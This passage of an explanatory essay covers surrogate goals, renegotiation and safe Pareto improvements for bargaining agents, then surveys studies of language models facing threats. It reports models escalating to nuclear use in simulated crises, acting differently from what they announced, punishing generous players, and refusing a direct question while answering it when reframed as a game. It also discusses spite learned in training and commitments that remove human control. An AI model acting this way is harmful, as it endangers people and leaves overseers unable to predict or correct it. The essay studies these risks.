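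| Burn $90, if the agent treats this the same way | +$84 | −$180 |

Alice is indifferent between the first two threats, so she might still choose the advertisements. Bob can give her a reason to switch by having his agent care equally about a slightly cheaper threat, as in the last row. He could also have the agent give in slightly less often to threats to run advertisements, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that this could backfire if Alice hasn't understood the surrogate goal and threatens him with advertisements.

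The surrogate goal removes only the damage Bob suffers when the agent refuses. It doesn't protect him from extortion, since he still leaves the market as often as before. It also helps little when a refusal does no damage beyond losing the deal. If Ana and Ben fail to agree, there is no attack to redirect.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could give a language model a surrogate goal without changing the rest of its behaviour. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced listing in its directory. The company threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost.

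The aim was to make the model give in to the burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on examples, so that it learned to answer both kinds of threat in the same way.
- **A three-step method** asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as the ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
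- **The three-step method with fine-tuning** also trained the model to do the rewriting.

The three-step method used a separate conversation for each step, so the model saw only an ordinary threat in the last one. A model that knows the threat is only to burn money may realise that Bob won't be hurt and refuse more often.

The researchers sampled 20 answers to each threat. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step methods did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning on a model's own answers worked better than fine-tuning on answers from a stronger model.

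The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, the model could stop money from being burnt, but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a well-designed surrogate goal should treat these situations as it would without the goal. The three-step method changed the probability of intervening by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by just over 5 points if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, mostly because the model refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores stayed about the same.

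The models were old by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting tasks that the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may follow a simple prompt much better, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for them.

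The default behaviour was also partly artificial. Some models refused nearly every threat, which would have made matching their behaviour trivial, so the researchers changed the instructions to get more varied answers. They also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can make a model treat two threats alike, but it didn't test whether a threatener would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and change its threat.

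### Will Alice believe it?

Alice will switch to burning money only if she trusts that the agent cares about it as much as Bob claims. In the example with a threat to burn $90, she gains very little by switching. If she thinks the agent gives in to burning threats less than 58.6% of the time, she expects to do better with the advertisements, so even an error of three percentage points would wipe out the gain. If the agent gave in to burning threats 57% of the time, the surrogate threat would have to cost her less than about $79 to be worth using. But the cheaper Bob makes such threats, the more Alice gains by threatening him.

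She can't easily check his claim by watching the agent either. She learns almost nothing from one refusal, because the agent also refuses 40% of ordinary threats. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on promises that are easier to check, such as a promise never to make a certain move. If a player breaks such a promise, the others can see it from how the game went. By then the game is over, so seeing it helps only if breaking the promise has consequences.

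### Renegotiation

Agents can also bargain as usual but prepare in case they fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this with computer programs that can read one another's code before acting.

In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for the people they work for. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, and the second is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the other. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing. Each assistant insists on its own person's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, so there is no meeting.

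A renegotiation program would handle this as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it bargains as it normally would.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both bargained normally.
3. If the result would be wasteful, each program names an outcome that is at least as good for both sides and better for at least one.
4. If the two programs name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they do what they would have done without renegotiation.

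Here, both assistants could name the third slot, and each person would get 1 instead of nothing. Neither assistant would have to lower its original demand or accept that the other's demand was fair.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent loses nothing by adding renegotiation to its strategy, provided it is certain that others won't treat it worse for doing so. If the other side names the same outcome, the agent does at least as well as before, and if not, nothing changes. But Ana and Ben could disagree about which outcome to name, just as they disagreed about the original deal.

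To make a match more likely, each program can list a set of outcomes it would accept and adjust this set to the program it is facing. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions about what the agents believe, DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each side can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. For the meeting, this payoff is 1 for each side. Being willing to accept so little is relatively safe, because a stubborn opponent gets no more than it would have got by giving in completely.

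This guarantee leaves Ana and Ben with (0, 0), the same as having no deal, because their frontier includes a deal that gives Ana nothing and one that gives Ben nothing. If they could first rule out every efficient deal except their two standards and the lotteries between them, the guarantee would rise to (6, 5.22). The lists from Yudkowsky's proposal would also lead to these payoffs if the penalty were tiny. So renegotiation works best when the two sides already agree to rule out most of the extreme deals.

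### Cheaper conflict can invite higher demands

These improvements are safe only if everyone keeps bargaining as before. An agent may start demanding more if it knows that a failed bargain will harm it less.

The 10-unit version of Chicken, where each player insists on 8 or gives way, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the players agree to renegotiate after a clash, so that each gets something instead of nothing. The first row below shows the original game, with both players randomising.

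| What each gets after a clash | How often each insists | Average for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.75 |
| 2 | Always | 2.0 |

The fallback makes insisting less risky, so both players insist more often and end up worse off. It would make both better off if they kept insisting 60% of the time. If each gets 2 from a clash, the same as from giving way to someone who insists, then insisting never does worse than giving way.

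Surrogate goals create a similar temptation. Once Bob knows that refusing can no longer hurt him, he may want his agent to refuse more often. If the agent gave in to burning threats only 20% of the time, Alice would lose $40 on average by making one, so she would go back to threatening Bob with advertisements.

DiGiovanni argues in a 2026 research agenda that the other side will take part only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands. With surrogate goals, the order of decisions may matter. If Bob's agent adopts the goal first and then decides how to bargain, it will care about the burnt money and be as cautious as before. But if Bob fixes his demands knowing that a failed threat won't hurt him, he has a reason to be reckless.

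*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) avoids the problem by improving all the outcomes together, so that each player's incentives stay the same. The players first promise to turn each combination of symbolic moves into a particular real outcome, and then announce their moves. One example starts with a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each player −9, and moves every payoff halfway to 5. A crash then gives each player −2, a payoff of 1 becomes 3, and a payoff of 3 becomes 4. Every difference between payoffs shrinks by half, so a player who would have insisted before has the same reason to insist now.

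The players need a surplus for these improvements. In that example, it comes from a wasteful-looking option that a selfish player would never choose but that has the highest total payoff. The 10-unit version has no such surplus, because every outcome except the crash already shares out all 10 units.

The players can do better by selling a contract to an outsider before they play. In it, they promise that if both insist, they will still produce the 10 units but give all of them to the contract's holder. A buyer who expects both to insist 36% of the time should pay up to 3.6 units. At that price, each player keeps 1.8 units whatever happens next, so the payment doesn't affect how they play. Each player's average rises from 3.2 to 5, the same as if they had agreed on an even split from the start.

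The method has strict conditions. The players mustn't commit to any moves before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also mustn't learn the price until they have played, because they could infer from it how the buyer expects them to behave. And after a clash, two players who have just failed to agree must still work together to produce 10 units for a stranger.

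Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their other methods on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements larger and much more common. But agreeing on which improvement to use tended to become harder, since payments let each side claim more of the gains. The players no longer have to settle what a fair deal would have been, but they may still argue about how to share the gains.

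### Compared with never conceding

Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in. If Alice believes this, she has no reason to threaten him, and he loses nothing. With the surrogate goal, he loses $180 on average because the agent still gives in 60% of the time.

But if Alice goes ahead anyway, perhaps because she committed to her threat before she learned about Bob's policy, never conceding costs him the full $500. If she would always threaten an agent with a surrogate goal, never conceding is the better policy for Bob only if the chance that she threatens him despite this policy is below 36%.

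If Bob never concedes, Alice also loses the $80 she expected to gain on average from threatening him, so she has a reason to commit to her threat before he can commit to refusing. The surrogate goal leaves her at least as well off as before, so she has no reason to stop him from adopting it. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage, and another is that Bob doesn't have to work out how strong Alice's position is. But anyone who thinks extortion shouldn't be profitable will consider it a serious drawback that Alice loses nothing.

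Bob can combine graded refusal with a surrogate goal. Under graded refusal, his agent would give in to Alice's threat slightly less than a third of the time. If she misjudged the agent and threatened to run the advertisements, Bob would lose about $433 on average. If the agent also had a surrogate goal and she threatened to burn money instead, he would lose about $100. The surrogate goal would still work if she were wrong about how often the agent gives in, as long as she knew that it treated both threats alike.

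This would ease DiGiovanni's worry about threateners who guess wrong, but only for agents whose goals someone can change and others can check. A kidnapped child's family can't make themselves care as much about a stranger's burnt money as about the child, and no kidnapper would believe them if they said they did.

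## How do AI agents respond to threats, and should they be built to punish?

AI agents often refuse unfair offers, and in simulated crises they tend to escalate when threatened. But small changes in wording can change what they do, so nobody can yet rely on them either to hold out or to give in. There is a good case for training agents to refuse unfair demands, but a weaker one for training them to retaliate, mainly because that training might also teach them to want to do harm for its own sake.

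Most of the evidence comes from tests of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and respond to a written prompt. Developers replace these models quickly, and the ones in the studies below are no longer the newest.

### Unfair offers

In ultimatum games, language models act more like people than like the theoretical responder who takes any positive offer. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies which found that models reject low offers unless the prompt tells them to act purely as rational maximisers. How closely they match people depends on the model and the prompt. A user who tells an agent to get as much money as possible may therefore get one that accepts an offer of 2 out of 10.

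Text unrelated to the offer can also affect how a model responds. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards sadness or disgust before showing them neutrally worded offers of less than half. Most models then rejected more offers, as people do in similar experiments. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this pattern from accounts of the human experiments. The same problem could arise in any ultimatum game with a language model. A model trained on accounts of Güth's experiment may repeat what people did in it, which would tell us little about how the model would handle a greedy landlord.

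*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which is closer to real bargaining, tested 17 models as personal agents negotiating with institutions on a user's behalf. When the institution made lowball offers, the share of negotiations that counted as faithful successes fell by 7 percentage points, with declines for 16 of the 17 models. Stonewalling lowered the share by 9 points, but only 12 models declined. A lower share could mean that agents conceded too much or that they lost the deal. Claims of urgency or authority had almost no effect on how often agents committed breaches, such as disclosing private information that the negotiation didn't require.

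### Punishing other players

Researchers have also given models the third-party game, in which an onlooker can pay to punish someone for an unfair division. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), GPT models punished only unfair divisions, and they punished the most unfair ones more often than people did. DeepSeek-v3 often punished unfair divisions and largely ignored the cost, while Qwen-2.5 rarely punished anyone. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but their results show how much the tendency to punish can vary between developers.

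*Outraged AI* (2025) used a 60-round version in which models also reported their emotions, and concluded that the models gave emotion more weight than cost when enforcing fairness. When a model reports outrage, it may only be describing what a person would feel, but an agent that ignores the cost of punishing would still be spending its user's money.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested punishment in a group project like the one played in Boston and Athens. Agents punished generous contributors more than others, and the chance to punish slightly lowered contributions. In people, this kind of punishment may be revenge, but being punished in one round barely predicted whether an agent would punish in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12 for models of different sizes. These agents would be poor at deterring anyone, because they punished generous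 players and didn't retaliate when attacked.

### Threats and simulated crises

Threats between AI agents seem to work less reliably than lies. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that coercion had small and inconsistent effects, and that breakdowns in talks largely offset its gains in negotiations between equals.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how models respond to threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose a real one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the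 time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| **Games in which it went as far as threatening an all-out nuclear strike** | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint, and then did. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate, and it lost every game. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

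The models may also have refused to concede because of the game's setup. Every game had a winner, and the prompts described one of the leaders as willing to take risks, so a model playing that role to win had little reason to concede. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could change the percentages a lot.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models single questions instead of having them play whole games. Across 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (ERNIE 4.5) to 23% (GLM-4.7). Almost all of these recommended only threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. We can't compare these figures directly with Payne's, because a game gives each side many chances to threaten or use nuclear weapons and an opponent that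 is also escalating. But they suggest that the models' aggression in Payne's games came partly from the interaction.

### The same question in different words

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the possible answers. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models were most likely to recommend nuclear options when advising North Korea. Three of the models were more likely to recommend nuclear options when the prompt included sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

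*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that something as minor as the language of the prompt can change models' decisions. Nine models advised a country that could destroy its rival without risk of retaliation, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. The rival had no nuclear weapons, so the study didn't test how models respond to nuclear threats.

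When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, the rates were 93% in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. With the English prompt in which its side was winning easily, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37%.

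Unpredictable answers aren't always a flaw in a bargainer. Graded refusal is also random, but its refusal rate depends on how greedy the demand is. A rate that depends on the language of the prompt doesn't deter greedy demands. Anyone who can run a copy of the agent can also exploit it by trying different wordings until one gets a concession, much as they could search for a deal that an exploitation classifier misses.

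### Do models do what they say?

In Payne's games, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only about 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but usually went further than it had announced once it moved towards nuclear weapons. These mismatches don't prove that the models misjudged their own policies, because bluffing was part of the game.

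Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and Claude Sonnet was especially likely to refuse. When the same decision was a move in an academic board game, all nine models took part, and most launched in many of the runs. A developer therefore can't learn how an agent will handle threats just by asking it.

### The case for refusing

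An agent that always concedes invites others to exploit the person it acts for. GPT-5.2's losses in the games without deadlines are one example. Payne also describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which an older generation of models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models cooperated so readily that they did disastrously in hostile environments, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents.

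If thousands of people use the same model, a company that bargains with all their agents will soon learn whether the model accepts an offer of 2 out of 10. It can learn just as easily that a model is firm. Refusers do well only if proposers can recognise them, and a widely used model that behaves consistently should be much easier to recognise than a stranger.

Each refusal would then also protect the model's other users. A developer could gain from a policy of refusing threats even when a user loses a deal because of it, much as a government can gain from refusing to pay a ransom even when the hostage's family suffers. But the user may never have agreed to accept that loss, so the developer should at least explain the policy and let users change it.

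Users might not object. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people considered it no less appropriate for an AI to refuse an ultimatum game offer on someone's behalf than for a person to refuse it. But people may feel differently when an agent turns down their own pay rise.

### How training could produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that, under at least some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake. This definition includes vengefulness but not punishment used only as a means to some other goal. Training may fail to distinguish between the two motives because it rewards behaviour, and both can produce the same behaviour.

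Suppose two agents in training have split 10 units evenly, and one then gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's. The attacker now has 4 units and the other agent has 2. The attack lowers the attacker's reward by 1 if training rewards each agent for its own total, but it makes the attacker the winner if training rewards whichever agent finishes ahead, even though the other agent did nothing wrong.

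Training could also reward spite because it makes an agent's threats believable, or because the agent is imitating people who retaliate even when it does them no good. Vengefulness can also start with a sensible policy. For example, agents might learn to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. Once they all cooperate, none of them carries out the punishment, so training never corrects it for being too harsh. An urge to punish may also be simpler to learn than working out each time whether punishing is worthwhile.

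The Center suggests rewarding agents for how much they earn rather than for beating others, replacing some competitive games in training, and filtering out examples of human spite. It doesn't want agents that never punish, and says developers need better tests to tell useful punishment from spite. The Center isn't confident that developers can prevent spite in an AI whose goals have already gone wrong. It concentrates on preferences because agents tend to preserve them, so a spiteful preference might last much longer than a bad bargaining habit.

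This concern rests mostly on theory and on human behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites evidence that people often take revenge without thinking about deterrence, sometimes in ways that deter nobody. The agents in the group project showed no sign of revenge, but they punished generous players, which suggests that agents also don't automatically punish in useful ways. The Center has since decided to narrow its experimental work on the personalities of AI models to malevolent ones, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

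Making an AI less spiteful could lead others to offer it worse deals if it seems less willing to hurt them. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may already have committed to their demands. But for the same reasons, they might barely react to an AI becoming firmer. This weakens the case for building an AI to punish threats, unless others can observe firmness more easily than spite.

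### False alarms

An agent that punishes threats will sometimes punish honest people. Suppose it receives 1,000 low offers, of which 50 come with threats and 950 are honest, and it classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will punish 45 of the threats and 95 of the honest offers, so about two-thirds of its punishments will fall on honest people.

Refusing all 95 offers would lose some good deals. Retaliating would harm 95 people who had done nothing wrong, and some of them might retaliate in turn. Stastny and colleagues saw a similar problem when their learning agents punished partners who simply had a different standard of fairness.

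Mistakes are even harder to spot in a crisis. In Payne's simulation, random accidents sometimes made a model's action more aggressive than the one it had chosen, and only that model was told. These accidents happened in 86% of games. An opponent that punished every escalation would have punished them too.

### Taking people out of the decision

A commitment deters best when nobody can call it off. Payne mentions experimental work suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more believable because it reduces human control. Reducing human control is also dangerous, because the people who could recognise a false alarm can no longer stop the response. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns about commitments that remove human judgement in this way.

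The same conflict exists on a smaller scale in everyday bargaining. If a user can override the agent, a threatener has a reason to keep pressing until the user does. But without that option, the user could lose a job or a home because of one mistake by the agent.

### Refuse, refer or wait

Developers could train agents to refuse unfair demands but never retaliate. Yudkowsky's and Samin's rules work this way, and the greediest proposers automatically lose the most from a refusal. If an agent wrongly judges a demand unfair, both sides lose the deal, but the agent does no further harm. Developers also never have to reward an agent for hurting anyone during training. Nobody has yet shown that a real agent would stick to such a policy under pressure, and the models in Payne's games went further than refusing.

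Refusal protects an agent only when the other side needs its agreement. In Payne's games, an opponent could take territory without that agreement, which is one reason GPT-5.2's restraint worked out badly. Refusal also does little against threats that the other side loses little by carrying out, though a credible surrogate goal, like those Oesterheld and colleagues tested, could limit the damage.

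A second option is to have agents refer threats to a person. Most nuclear-armed states already support a version of this policy. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Referral can also help in bargaining. An agent that has no authority to accept less than 5 can't give in to a demand for 8, so there is no point in pressing it.

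But the threatener can then pressure the person, who may well pay, as many families of hostages do. The threatener can also set a deadline too short for anyone to reply. The agent then needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers, and that rule becomes its policy on threats in practice. Agents also may not ask for help reliably. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, agents facing an institution that stonewalled them could always take the matter further, but did so only 56% of the time.

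Developers could also leave the question to later, more capable systems, which Samin expects to solve it themselves. DiGiovanni is less sure, because AIs or the people supervising them might make early commitments that rule out better solutions later. The Center on Long-Term Risk has started testing whether current models are willing to make such commitments. These tests can reveal unwise choices by today's models but can't show that later models will choose well.

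Agents will still have a policy during the wait, because they already bargain for people and their training has given them some tendency to refuse or concede, whether or not anyone chose it. For ordinary purchases and contracts, refusing without retaliating looks like the best default, with a person deciding when the stakes are high. Developers can revise that default if it turns out to be wrong, although a threatener who knows this may hold out for the revision.
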